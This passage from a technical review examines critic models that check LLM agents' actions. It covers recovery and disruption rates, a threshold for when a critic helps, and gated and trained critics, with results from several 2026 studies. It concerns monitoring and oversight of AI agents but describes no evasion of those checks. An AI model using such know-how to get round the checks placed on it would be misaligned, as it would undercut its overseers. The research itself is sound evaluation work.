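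Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues attribute this to what the critic could see. The acting agents checked the current state before only about 7% of their actions, and the critic couldn't check it at all, so both were guessing from the same incomplete record. The critic's prompt may also have contributed, since most of it explains when to reject a repeated action and it includes no instruction to check an action's requirements one by one.

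The critic didn't help with impossible tasks either. Ten further tasks had no solution, and the right response was to say so. Across the four models, agents without a critic recognised this in 5 of 40 runs, and agents with a critic never did. In Apple's study, by contrast, reviewers were most useful when no tool fitted the request. Comparing a short list of tools with one request is much easier than establishing that no sequence of actions can reach a goal.

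Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend replacing the critic with a validator, a program that checks each action against formal rules and blocks every forbidden one. In their environment, this would turn every fatal mistake into an error message, although they leave open whether the agents would then recover. A validator requires formally written rules, as would replacing the airline critic with a few lines of code.

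### A reviewer that could replace the call

Sawarni and colleagues used newer models, with GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5 as the acting agents and GPT-6 Luna, set to reason at length, as the reviewer. The agents handled retail customers in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. The reviewer received the store's policy, the tool descriptions, the conversation and the proposed call, but couldn't query the database.

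The harness randomly either sent each proposed call to the critic or ran it directly. Reviewed and unreviewed calls therefore arise in otherwise similar situations, so comparing them can estimate what a review contributes at a particular kind of step. Comparing whole runs with and without a critic gives only the total effect.

For GPT-5 nano, a review made the conversation more likely to succeed, whether the reviewed call looked something up or changed a record. The effect was statistically clear for cancelling orders and changing items, but not for changing a payment method. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing a lookup had almost no effect on average, though it helped when the agent fetched a customer's account details.

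Sawarni and colleagues also tested the same agents and reviewer on ToolSandbox, a simulated phone with tools for messages, contacts and reminders. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing the calls that build a timestamp from a date and time raised the final score by an estimated 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). They looked at 49 overlapping groups of calls and didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so two or three could appear to have an effect by chance. They recommend confirming any promising group in a separate experiment.

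These gains may not come from criticism alone, because when the reviewer replaced a call, a model that reasoned at length took over a step from one that reasoned little. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain if the reviewer could only object and the acting agent had to find the correction itself.

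## When a check helps and when it does harm

A critic can cause an agent to complete a task it would have failed, or to fail one it would have completed. The change in overall accuracy shows only the number of tasks gained minus the number lost. To count both, a developer has to run the same tasks with and without the critic and compare the outcomes task by task.

### Counting recoveries and disruptions

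Tanveer's experiment on 100 olympiad problems allows such a comparison. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reviewed its own solutions, the outcomes were:

| | Wrong with review | Right with review |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong alone** | 39 | 9 |
| **Right alone** | 3 | 49 |

The nine problems in the top right are recoveries and the three in the bottom left are disruptions, so the review produced a net gain of six. The other 88 don't affect the result.

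Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, a study from the AI company Writer, express this with three rates. The failure rate $p$ is the share of tasks that the agent fails alone. The recovery rate $r$ is the share of those failures that succeed with the critic, and the disruption rate $d$ is the share of the agent's successes that fail with it. Out of $N$ tasks, the critic recovers $N \cdot p \cdot r$ and disrupts $N \cdot (1-p) \cdot d$, so the success rate changes by

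$$\Delta = p \cdot r - (1-p) \cdot d.$$

The check helps only if $p \cdot r$ is larger than $(1-p) \cdot d$. Adding $p \cdot d$ to both sides and dividing by $r + d$ turns this into a threshold for the failure rate:

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

Gemini's self-review recovered 9 of the 48 problems it had failed ($r$ = 19%) and disrupted 3 of the 52 it had solved ($d$ = 6%). The review helped because Gemini's 48% failure rate was above the 24% threshold. With gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, there were 12 recoveries and no disruptions, so the threshold was zero.

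The better the acting agent is, the smaller the share of its successes a critic can spoil before it does more harm than good. If a critic recovers half of all failures, an agent that fails half its tasks gains if the critic spoils less than half of its successes. An agent that fails one task in ten gains only if the critic spoils less than 5.6% of its successes.

Both rates also depend on what the acting agent does with an objection. In Tanveer's self-review, the revision corrected only nine of the 41 wrong answers that the reviewer rejected. The reviewer also rejected 18 right answers, of which the agent kept 15 and changed three, all to wrong ones. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, its accuracy would have fallen to 43%. The disruption rate was low because the agent mostly ignored bad objections, and a more obedient agent might have done much worse with the same reviewer.

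Repairs often fail even after a model notices an error. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied self-correction and debates between models from four families. When a model rejected an earlier answer, its replacement was wrong in 53% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. Attempts to reduce disruptions can also reduce recoveries. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026), an explicit menu of actions eliminated disruptions for one of two models, but that model then also declined useful interventions.

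*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already defined the same two rates for models that correct themselves, and *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extended them to repeated rounds. If $r$ and $d$ stay constant, each round moves the success rate closer to $r/(r+d)$. For a critic with $r = 20\%$ and $d = 10\%$, that value is 67%, so every round would improve an agent that starts at 40% and worsen one that starts at 90%.

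The formula gives disruptions and recoveries equal weight. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) instead assigns separate costs to breaking good work and to leaving a fault in place. If a disruption costs $k$ times as much as a recovery saves, the threshold becomes $kd/(r+kd)$. Suppose a disruption by an airline's critic sends the customer to a human agent, which costs $20, while a recovery prevents a wrong booking that would cost $400. Then $k$ is 0.05. If the critic's recovery and disruption rates are equal, it does more good than harm once the agent fails more than about 5% of its tasks, instead of the 50% required under equal weighting.

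### Apple's helpfulness and harmfulness

Ta and colleagues call their reviewers' rates of repair and damage helpfulness and harmfulness. For o3-mini, these were 36.8% and 11.7%.

The study's abstract defines them as shares of the agent's errors and of its correct responses. That makes them the same as $r$ and $d$, with a threshold of

$$\frac{0.117}{0.368 + 0.117} = 24\%.$$

But GPT-4o alone failed only 9.1% of BFCL's relevance suite and 15.1% of its irrelevance category. The formula predicts that the reviewer would lower the relevance score by about 7 points. In the experiment, the score rose slightly, from 90.9% without a reviewer to 91.8% with one. If $r$ was 36.8%, the reviewer spoiled only about 2.7% of the correct responses.

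The metrics section defines both figures differently, as shares of all test cases. That can't be right, because a reviewer can't correct errors in 36.8% of all cases if the agent makes errors in only 9% to 15% of them.

The two percentages may refer to some smaller group, such as the cases where feedback changed the response, but this is a guess. The denominators determine what the ratio of about 3 to 1 that Ta and colleagues emphasise means. If both figures share a denominator, the reviewer repaired about three responses for each one it spoiled, and it helped regardless of the failure rate. If the figures are $r$ and $d$, the reviewer helps only an agent that fails about a quarter of its tasks or more.

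The ratio can still rank reviewers that worked with the same agent on the same tasks. It was 2.1 for GPT-4o with a short prompt, 2.7 for GPT-4o with a longer prompt and 3.1 for o3-mini, and accuracy on both groups of tasks rose in that order. However, the ratio doesn't establish that a reviewer is worth having. With the reviewer whose ratio was 2.1, the relevance score was 89.5%, lower than without a reviewer.

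### A critic that predicted failure well

Vasudev and colleagues tested whether a critic that is good at predicting failure is also good at preventing it. Their critic was a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, which they kept small to limit delay. They trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, each labeled by whether the run eventually succeeded.

The critic's AUROC on tasks outside its training set was 0.94, meaning it ranked a step from a failed run as riskier than one from a successful run 94% of the time. Chance would give 0.5. AUROC measures only how well the critic ranks steps, not how many false alarms a particular cutoff produces or whether intervening would help. This critic had also learned to recognise runs that end badly, which is easier than finding the step at fault.

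The critic intervened when it put the probability of failure above 60%. In one version, the harness undid the agent's last action and let it try again. In the other, the harness let the action stand but added a warning that said "The LLM critic model predicts this action may lead to task failure" and asked the agent to reconsider its approach. Vasudev and colleagues tested four variants, running each version with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence. Each run allowed at most 15 actions and three interventions.

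The experiments used three benchmarks. HotPotQA supplied 100 questions that require facts from more than one document. GAIA supplied 30 tasks for general assistants, which involve the web, other tools and sometimes images. ALFWorld, the simulated household from the *Reflexion* experiments, supplied 202 tasks. The critic's training data came from HotPotQA and GAIA, but not ALFWorld.

| Benchmark | Acting agent | Alone | Best variant | Worst variant |
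|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

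On HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 points even with the best variant, while the same critic barely affected GLM-4.7. No variant improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. On ALFWorld, where all three agents failed most of the time, the largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B with the warning.

MiniMax's losses are far too large to be due to chance. Most of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since the tests could reliably detect only changes of about 5 points on HotPotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld. The evidence for the 2.8-point gain is also weak. Its p-value of 0.014 comes from a one-sided test, and if it is uncorrected, like the values in the study's tables, it is slightly above the 0.0125 threshold for the best of four variants.

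Vasudev and colleagues attribute the differences between agents to their recovery and disruption rates, but the published rates don't fit the results well. For Qwen-3-8B, the rates pooled over HotPotQA and GAIA are 17% and 22% respectively, so a critic should help when the agent fails more than 56% of tasks. Qwen failed 81% of the GAIA tasks, yet every variant of the critic made its results worse. For MiniMax, the appendix lists 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries, which would nearly cancel out, but the ratio given in the text is 7.3 disruptions for each recovery. The success rates in the table above are probably more reliable.

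### Interruptions at the first steps

Every disruption that Vasudev and colleagues found was on a task that the agent had solved within its first two steps when working alone. One task was to name the star of the sitcom *Roseanne* who is in *Scream 2*, and Qwen-3-8B immediately had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf. The critic intervened, the agent started a search, and the search triggered another intervention. This continued until the agent ran out of steps without answering.

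MiniMax often got stuck in such loops. It left 3.3% of the HotPotQA questions unanswered when it worked alone and 46.1% when it worked with the critic.

The same kind of interruption also produced the recoveries. Qwen first guessed wrong when asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, but the interruptions pushed it to do research that led to the right answer. A vague warning makes the agent doubt what it has just done, which helps only if the agent had made a mistake.

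Vasudev and colleagues suggest that the critic should not intervene in the first two steps, a rule that recovered 2 to 3 points. Under a stricter rule that allowed interventions only after step 5, Qwen scored 53% on HotPotQA, compared with 57% without a critic. On ALFWorld, the stricter rule removed the critic's benefit. Qwen completed 5.8% of the tasks with late warnings, the same as without a critic, and 4.3% when the harness undid late actions.

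In longer tasks, a check that waits can come too late. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Half of these runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12, but the first visible failure came only around step 16. Advice to leave the early steps alone may suit questions that an agent can answer from memory but be wrong for an hour-long programming task.

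### Perfect intervention and a second run

Even a critic that never raised a false alarm would have gained little in this setup. Vasudev and colleagues calculated what would happen on HotPotQA if the critic intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail. They compared this with running the agent twice and always choosing the better result:

| Acting agent | Alone | Perfect intervention | Perfect choice between two runs |
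|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

With perfect intervention, $d$ is zero, so the gain is $p \cdot r$. Qwen gained 7.7 points with a failure rate of 43%, so intervention rescued about 18% of the failed runs. The other 82% still failed, even though the critic was right to object.

The second run looks better in every row, but it needs a judge that always recognises the better result. When Vasudev and colleagues used their critic as the judge, it chose correctly in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen, but there were too few cases to draw a conclusion. A second run also isn't an option if the first has already done something that can't be undone, such as selling the customer a seat.

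These ceilings apply to one kind of intervention. A critic that told the agent what was wrong could have a higher $r$, which would raise the ceiling on perfect intervention.

### Critics that say what is wrong

An obvious objection to Vasudev and colleagues is that their critic was tiny and its warnings contained almost no evidence. "This action may lead to task failure" doesn't identify which fact the agent should check. Their ablation supports this objection. When the harness interrupted Qwen-3-8B at random, about as often as the critic did, the agent scored 49% on HotPotQA. With the critic, which had an AUROC of 0.94, it scored 51%.

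They also tried a larger critic and a more detailed message. The larger critic, with 14 billion parameters, predicted failure no better than the smaller one, but it had the same limited training data. The more detailed message was a short explanation written by the acting agent's own model. It raised Qwen from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score without a critic, and lowered MiniMax from 36.7% to 24.7%. However, the model that wrote the explanation knew no more than the agent, and the prompt told the agent to stop and try a different approach, so an agent that was right had even more reason to abandon its answer.

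*RIPPLE* (2026) tested the effect of a critique's content by stopping coding agents at the same point in the same run and changing only the critique in the prompt. Compared with no critique, one with a specific diagnosis and a direction for the repair raised the recovery rate by 23.1 points. A generic critique of the same length and style, similar to the warnings in the Writer study, raised it by only 2.2 points. A critique that pointed in the wrong direction lowered it by 14.2 points and made more passing tests fail.

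A similar contrast appears in Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*. A fixed program watched for signs of trouble, such as an agent repeating the same action. It then added either a standard message or advice from a stronger model that had read the recent steps. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems to fix, the success rates were:

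| Acting agent | Alone | Standard message | Advice from a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 58.0% |

Some of the gain must come from the stronger model's knowledge of the problem, so it doesn't measure the effect of criticism alone. Strong models can also give harmful advice. Liu and colleagues tested a rival method in which the stronger model reads a finished run and writes a new plan for another attempt. It lowered the success rate of two of the three agents. One plan directed the agent to a file that didn't exist, and the agent spent its first ten steps looking for it.

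A small critic can help too if it has the right training. Zhao and colleagues trained critics from the same 0.6-billion-parameter model as the Writer study and from a 1.7-billion-parameter version. They used 5,680 decision points, labelled by whether an intervention was likely to help the agent finish, and separately taught the critics to describe the problem and suggest a minimal correction. One of their coding agents, Qwen3-Coder, went from solving 15 of 50 tasks to solving 22. It had plenty of room for improvement because it had been failing most of the tasks.

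The broadest test with recent agents comes from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*. They gave seven coding models, including Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.7-Code, the same inexpensive critic, Qwen3.7-Plus. The critic started in a fresh context once the agent had finished. It could run its own checks in the agent's workspace but couldn't change the work, and it returned its findings for the agent to act on. For comparison, the harness sometimes just rejected the finished work and told the agent to continue, with no critic at all. The ranges below cover four versions of the critic and three versions of the plain rejection, averaged over the seven agents:

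| | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Success alone | 55.1% | 70.9% |
| Gain with a critic | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 3.9 to 6.6 points |
| Gain with a plain rejection | 2.1 to 6.0 points | 4.1 to 6.2 points |
| Cost with a critic, relative to alone | 1.13 to 1.25 | 1.00 to 1.04 |
| Cost with a plain rejection, relative to alone | 1.60 to 1.76 | 1.48 to 1.56 |

The critic lowered the score in only five of the 56 combinations of agent, benchmark and version. MiniMax-M2.5, a later version of the model that collapsed in the Writer study, gained 5 to 14 points in all eight of its combinations. On SWE-bench Verified the agents failed only 29% of the tasks, so a net gain means the disruption rate was less than about 0.4 times the recovery rate.

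The critic sometimes found a specific failure for the agent to work on. In one task, MiniMax had written a search pattern for log files and declared it finished. The critic tested the pattern on a line with the date before the network address. The pattern missed that line, and MiniMax fixed it.

On SWE-bench Verified, however, a plain rejection achieved almost the same gain as the critic. Much of the benefit there may have come from making the agent keep working, and the critic's main advantage was that it cost less. The test was also small, with three attempts at each of 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench and a similarly limited selection from SWE-bench Verified.

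Zhang and colleagues' study differed from the Writer study in almost every way, including the agents, the critic, the tasks and when the critic stepped in. Its results show that critics don't always cause the collapse, but we can't tell from them which difference prevented it. The comparisons in *RIPPLE* and by Liu and colleagues suggest that the content of the message matters a lot.

Stronger models still introduce errors when they revise. *SIRIS* (2026) tested whether models can tell when an error in a simulation matters, and then had them review their own choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of only two. There was no separate critic in this test, but the results suggest that a developer can't assume $d$ is negligible just because the models are recent.

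### A pilot before deployment

Since $r$ and $d$ vary so much, Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring them first. The developer runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic, estimates the three rates, and deploys the critic only if $p$ exceeds the threshold by a safety margin.

Their own pilot used 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen-3-8B and gave $p = 0.89$, $r = 0.12$ and $d = 0.56$. The threshold and the expected change are

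$$\frac{0.56}{0.12 + 0.56} = 0.82, \qquad 0.89 \cdot 0.12 - 0.11 \cdot 0.56 = 0.045.$$

The failure rate is above the threshold, and the expected gain is about 4.5 points. In 100 tasks, the critic would turn about eleven failures into successes and about six successes into failures. Those six are more than half of the agent's successes, but the critic still helps overall because the agent succeeds so rarely.

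The pilot correctly indicated a gain but overestimated its size. In the full test on 202 tasks, the agent alone succeeded only 5.8% of the time, about half as often as in the pilot. With that failure rate and the pilot's values for $r$ and $d$, the formula predicts a gain of 8 points, but the best variant gained 2.8.

We should expect such errors from a pilot this small. An agent that succeeds on 11% of 50 tasks has five or six successes, and the estimate of $d$ rests on those alone. Repeating the tasks helps a little. The published rates are consistent with 150 runs, three for each task, with 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions. Even if all these runs were independent and recoveries and disruptions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The 95% interval for the gain, again assuming independent runs, would be about −2 to +11 percentage points.

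A pilot that ran 50 tasks once would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. That is precise enough to reveal a collapse like MiniMax's, but far too imprecise to confirm a modest gain. If a critic changes the outcome of one task in ten, a developer needs roughly 1,000 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues also warn against applying the rates from one kind of task, such as answering questions, to another, such as writing code.

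A pilot should also include a second run without the critic, because agents don't always get the same result twice. Choosing the better of two runs could gain Qwen-3-8B up to 11 points on HotPotQA, which means that on about 11% of the tasks, a second run succeeded where the first had failed, with no critic involved. If runs vary that much, a critic that never intervened would appear to have a recovery rate of 26% and a disruption rate of 19%. Using the same random seed for both runs may remove part of this variation. The remaining variation cancels out on average in the overall gain, but it inflates $r$ and $d$, and a developer could mistake it for an effect of the critic.

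## Choosing when to call the critic, and learning from its critiques

A pilot can show whether a critic is worth using on average, but the agent needs help at only some steps of a run. A developer can therefore call the critic only where it is likely to help. The developer can also train the critic, or the acting agent, on the results of earlier critiques.

### What one call is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected benefit of finding something out before acting. Park, Im and Kwon (2026), in *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, apply this idea to critics. Write $z$ for the agent's situation at a step, $\Delta$ for the improvement that a call would bring, and $c$ for the cost of the call in the same units. The harness should call the critic when

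$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid z] > c.$$

Nobody can compute the left side exactly, because it depends on how the rest of the run would go with and without the call. Park and colleagues approximate it with three quantities. If $e$ is the chance that the agent's next action is wrong, $\rho$ the chance that the critic corrects a wrong action, and $\gamma$ the average gain from a correction, the call is worth about $\rho\gamma e$. The harness should then call the critic when

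$$e > \frac{c}{\rho\gamma}.$$

Suppose correcting a wrong action saves the airline $40 on average, the critic corrects half of the wrong actions, and each call to the critic costs $1, including the customer's waiting time. A call is then worth its cost when the chance of an error is above 5%.

This estimate has no term for disruption. If the critic spoils a right action with probability $\sigma$, and each spoiled action loses as much as a correction gains, the threshold becomes

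$$e > \frac{\sigma + c/\gamma}{\rho + \sigma}.$$

With $\sigma$ at 10%, the airline's threshold rises from 5% to about 21%. It would still be 17% if calls to the critic took no money or time, so there is a reason to limit them even then.

### SAG's gate, step by step

Park and colleagues' system, SAG ("Self-improving Agent with Gated critique"), has a gate, a rule that decides at each step whether to call the critic. The gate uses the agent's indecision as a proxy for the chance of an error. It needs a finite list of allowed actions, such as the commands a simulated household accepts at that moment.

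The acting model first writes its reasoning. The harness then scores each allowed action by how probable its text is under the model, averaged over the action's tokens so that long commands aren't at a disadvantage. It rescales these scores into probabilities $q(a)$ that sum to 1 over the $n$ allowed actions.

The gate takes two measurements from these probabilities. Normalised entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the whole list:

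$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_a q(a)\ln q(a).$$

It is 0 when one action has all the probability and 1 when every action is equally likely. The margin compares only the two most probable actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$:

$$m = \ln q(a_1) - \ln q(a_2).$$

The harness calls the critic when the score is above 0.4. The score is the entropy, plus 1 if the margin is below 0.2, meaning that the top action is less than about 1.22 times as probable as the runner-up. Because the added 1 alone exceeds 0.4, either an entropy above 0.4 or a margin below 0.2 is enough to trigger a call.

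Here is the calculation for two steps with four allowed actions each. The probabilities are invented:

| | Clear step | Ambiguous step |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.94, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.48, 0.44, 0.05, 0.03 |
| Entropy before normalising | 0.288 | 0.968 |
| Normalised entropy (divided by $\ln 4 = 1.386$) | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Margin | $\ln(0.94/0.03) = 3.44$ | $\ln(0.48/0.44) = 0.09$ |
| Bonus for a small margin | 0 | 1 |
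| Score | 0.21 | 1.70 |
| Decision | Act | Call the critic |

The entropy alone would have triggered the second call. The margin matters when the list is longer, because a tie between two actions out of thirty leaves the normalised entropy low, whereas a tie between two out of five or fewer always puts it above 0.4. In one logged run, the agent had to put two pillows on a sofa in a room with more than two dozen pieces of furniture. When it stood at the sofa with the first pillow, the entropy was only 0.20 and the margin was 0.06. The score of 1.20 triggered a call, and the critic told the agent to put the pillow down before looking for the second one.

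The critic reads the context, the agent's reasoning and the allowed actions, and returns a short rationale with a suggested action. The harness executes that suggestion, or the agent's own first choice if the critic's output isn't an allowed action. The acting agent never weighs the critic's objections, so it can't reject bad ones the way Gemini mostly did in Tanveer's experiment.

The gate can call the critic needlessly or miss a mistake. An agent choosing between two equally promising cabinets to search is uncertain, but a critic has nothing useful to add. An agent can also be confidently wrong, which Park and colleagues acknowledge is difficult for any gate that relies on the agent's own uncertainty.

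Park and colleagues' theoretical argument doesn't remove this problem. They assume that $q(a)$ is the true chance that action $a$ is right, and show that high entropy then permits a high risk of error. But if the assumption held, the risk would be $1 - q(a_1)$, and the gate could use that number directly.

They also tested the score on 178 decisions in BabyAI, a simulated grid world whose built-in planner can serve as a reference. The agent disagreed with the planner on 17.8% of decisions in the lowest-scoring quarter and 45.5% in the highest-scoring quarter. The score is therefore informative, but a gate that called the critic on the higher-scoring half of the decisions would still have missed about a third of the disagreements. Some of these may not have been errors, since a task can have more than one good next step.

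### What the gate and the critic each contributed

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, as both acting agent and critic. The test was the 134 tasks of ALFWorld, the simulated household. One complication is that SAG also trains during the test. After every ten successes, the harness fine-tunes the acting model on the actions from all successful runs so far, including actions that the critic suggested. Each task counts only once, but later tasks benefit from training on earlier ones. The comparison therefore needs controls that train in the same way:

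| Setup | Trains on its successes | Critic | Success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | No | None | 24.6% | 55,000 |
| ReAct with training | Yes | None | 30.2% | 57,000 |
| SAG without its critic | Yes | None | 33.0% | 50,000 |
| SAG without its gate | Yes | Every step | 62.0% | 282,000 |
| LAC with training | Yes | Every step | 74.2% | 341,000 |
| SAG | Yes | Gated | 78.3% | 56,000 |

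LAC is an earlier method in which a critic rates the candidate actions at every step. Training without a critic added only 6 to 8 points, so most of SAG's gain depends on the critic. SAG used barely more tokens than ReAct, probably because successful runs end sooner, which offsets the tokens used by the few calls to the critic.

How much the gate itself improves success is less clear. Park and colleagues report 62.0% success for a critic called at every step in one experiment and 74.8% in another with the same 7B model, and they don't explain the difference. The gate's advantage is therefore 16 points in one comparison and 3.5 in the other. With 134 tasks, a gap of 3.5 points could easily be chance. The gate cuts token use about fivefold either way.

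Park and colleagues also don't compare their gate with one that makes the same number of calls at random steps. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell whether the gate picks good moments or whether two or three calls at almost any moment would be enough.

Another test measured the critic's effect without any training. The gated critic raised the agent's success rate from 24.6% to 72.3%, using an average of three calls per task. That is a surprisingly large gain from a second copy of the same small model. The critic's prompt includes instructions to check whether the agent has the right object and whether it is repeating a failed search. Putting those instructions in the acting agent's own prompt might provide some of the same benefit without a critic.

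Stronger agents gained less. A 14B model from the same family completed 77.2% of the tasks without a critic and 82.1% with SAG, and a 32B model went from 79.1% to 87.2%.

The threshold of 0.4 isn't critical. Lowering it to 0.2 raised success by less than a point and token use by about a third, while raising it to 0.7 cut success to 66.1%. A bigger obstacle in practice is that the gate needs the model's token probabilities and a list of allowed actions. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the agent writes its own search queries, so the gate works only after the first search, when the agent can choose among links. An airline agent that fills in flight numbers and dates has no such list either.

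### Measuring the value instead of guessing it

A developer who can reset the environment can measure how an intervention at each step would have changed the outcome. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, did this for 1,864 runs by two agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The tasks came from ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld (where an agent writes code to operate simulated phone apps). For every step except the last, they replayed the run up to that point, inserted a message and let the agent continue to the end. They did this with each of four kinds of message, for about 82,000 continuations in total. A message's value is the final score with it minus the original run's score.

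One kind of message came from a critic with tools. The harness copied the environment at that step and put a second agent, the critic, into the copy. The critic was instructed to stop pursuing the task and verify the work so far. It could query the apps, for example to check whether a payment had gone through, but was told to change nothing. It then judged the work correct or incorrect and, if incorrect, gave a corrected next step for the original agent to run. If it found no fault, it sent no message.

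The other messages were the agent's own reflection on its progress, a next action chosen by the stronger model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and advice based on a note of mistakes the agent had made on other tasks.

The measurements cast doubt on the idea behind SAG's gate. Li and colleagues computed 14 measures of the agent's uncertainty at each step. Together, they distinguished failed runs from successful ones moderately well, with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but no single measure was good at finding the step where a message would help. The best was the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its own step was correct. Within a failed run, its median rank correlation with the benefit of the note-based advice was only 0.15. These agents and measures differ from SAG's, so the result doesn't directly contradict Park and colleagues.

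In the failed runs that a message could rescue, messages helped most in the middle of the run, while the first error, as judged in hindsight, usually fell in the last third. A critic trained to locate errors may therefore not be the best guide to when the agent needs advice.

Li and colleagues used the measurements to train a monitor called VoS, for "Value of Steering". It uses the 14 uncertainty measures and the step number to predict how much a message would change the final score. The training data include successful runs, where a message can only do harm, so the prediction accounts for disruption, unlike SAG's estimate.

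A second safeguard limits how often the monitor intervenes in runs that would have succeeded. The developer chooses a limit $\alpha$, such as 10%, and sets the threshold so that at most that share of the successful training runs has any step above it. The monitor can make a run fail only if it intervenes, so $\alpha$ is also an upper bound on the disruption rate. This bound is only approximate on new tasks, because the threshold comes from the training runs.

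One version of VoS intervenes during the run, and the other waits until the end and can roll back to an earlier step. The first is closer to a check tool. It improved on the unassisted agent in all six of its settings, but these headline results used the note-based advice, not the critic. For Gemma, the gains in percentage points during the run were:

| Message | AppWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
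| Advice based on past mistakes | +4.6 | +8.1 | +5.8 |
| Action from a stronger model | +1.5 | +3.1 | +3.7 |
| Critic in a copied environment | +0.2 | +2.7 | +4.2 |
| The agent's own reflection | +1.0 | +1.8 | +0.2 |

The critic did worse than the note-based advice on every benchmark, even though only the critic could inspect the environment. The note may have helped more because it described mistakes this particular agent tends to make. The critic may also have made little use of its access. With Qwen as the model, it averaged 1.06 model calls per intervention on AppWorld, which suggests that it usually gave its verdict without looking anything up. With Gemma, it averaged three calls.

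Limiting interventions also mattered. Intervening once in every AppWorld run lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points, whereas VoS raised it by about one point. When VoS could intervene without any limit on harm, its gain was smaller in nine of the 12 settings.

Some of the gain came from giving the agent a second try, not from the advice. Li and colleagues also resumed each run from the same step without a message. For Gemma on ALFWorld, the version that rolls back gained 10.7 points in total, only 5.0 points more than resuming without a message did.

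The method's main drawback is the work needed to collect its training data. A developer has to rerun the agent from every step and collect new outcomes for each kind of task, agent and message. The benefit during the run was also modest compared with using training data that is easier to collect. On AppWorld, a monitor for Gemma that learned from the measured outcomes reached 73.6%, compared with 72.5% for one that learned only which runs had failed.

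### An agent with three calls to spend

A gate isn't necessary if the acting agent can decide when to call the critic. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent at most three critic calls per run and focuses on making each critique more useful. Its method, Caddie, trains the critic and leaves the acting agent unchanged.

Training uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. One round goes as follows:

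1. The acting agent works on a task up to a randomly chosen step.
2. The critic reads the run so far and writes 16 different critiques, each with an analysis and some advice.
3. For each critique, the agent continues from that same step to the end of the task.
4. A critique earns a reward of 1 if the agent then succeeds and 0 if it fails.
5. The training makes the critiques with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

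The size of each adjustment depends on how a critique did relative to the other 15. With $R_i$ for its reward, $\mu$ for the group's average and $s$ for the standard deviation, it is proportional to

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{s}.$$

If four of the 16 continuations succeed, $\mu$ is 0.25 and $s$ is 0.43, so the four successful critiques get +1.73 each and the other twelve get −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the group contains no information about which critique was better, so training skips it. A bad critique sometimes earns a reward because the agent gets lucky, but this should average out over many rounds. Running five continuations per critique instead of one gave similar results.

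Nobody has to label individual steps or write example critiques. But the method compares critiques only with each other, so the critic learns what to say when called, not whether it should have been called. It also can't decline to comment, because the required format doesn't allow an empty critique.

Polezhaev and colleagues trained critics from Qwen3-4B, with another copy of Qwen3-4B as the acting agent. They tested them on ALFWorld and on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require two to four facts from different passages. In one version of MuSiQue the agent searches 20 supplied passages, and in the other it searches Wikipedia:

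| Critic | MuSiQue, supplied passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
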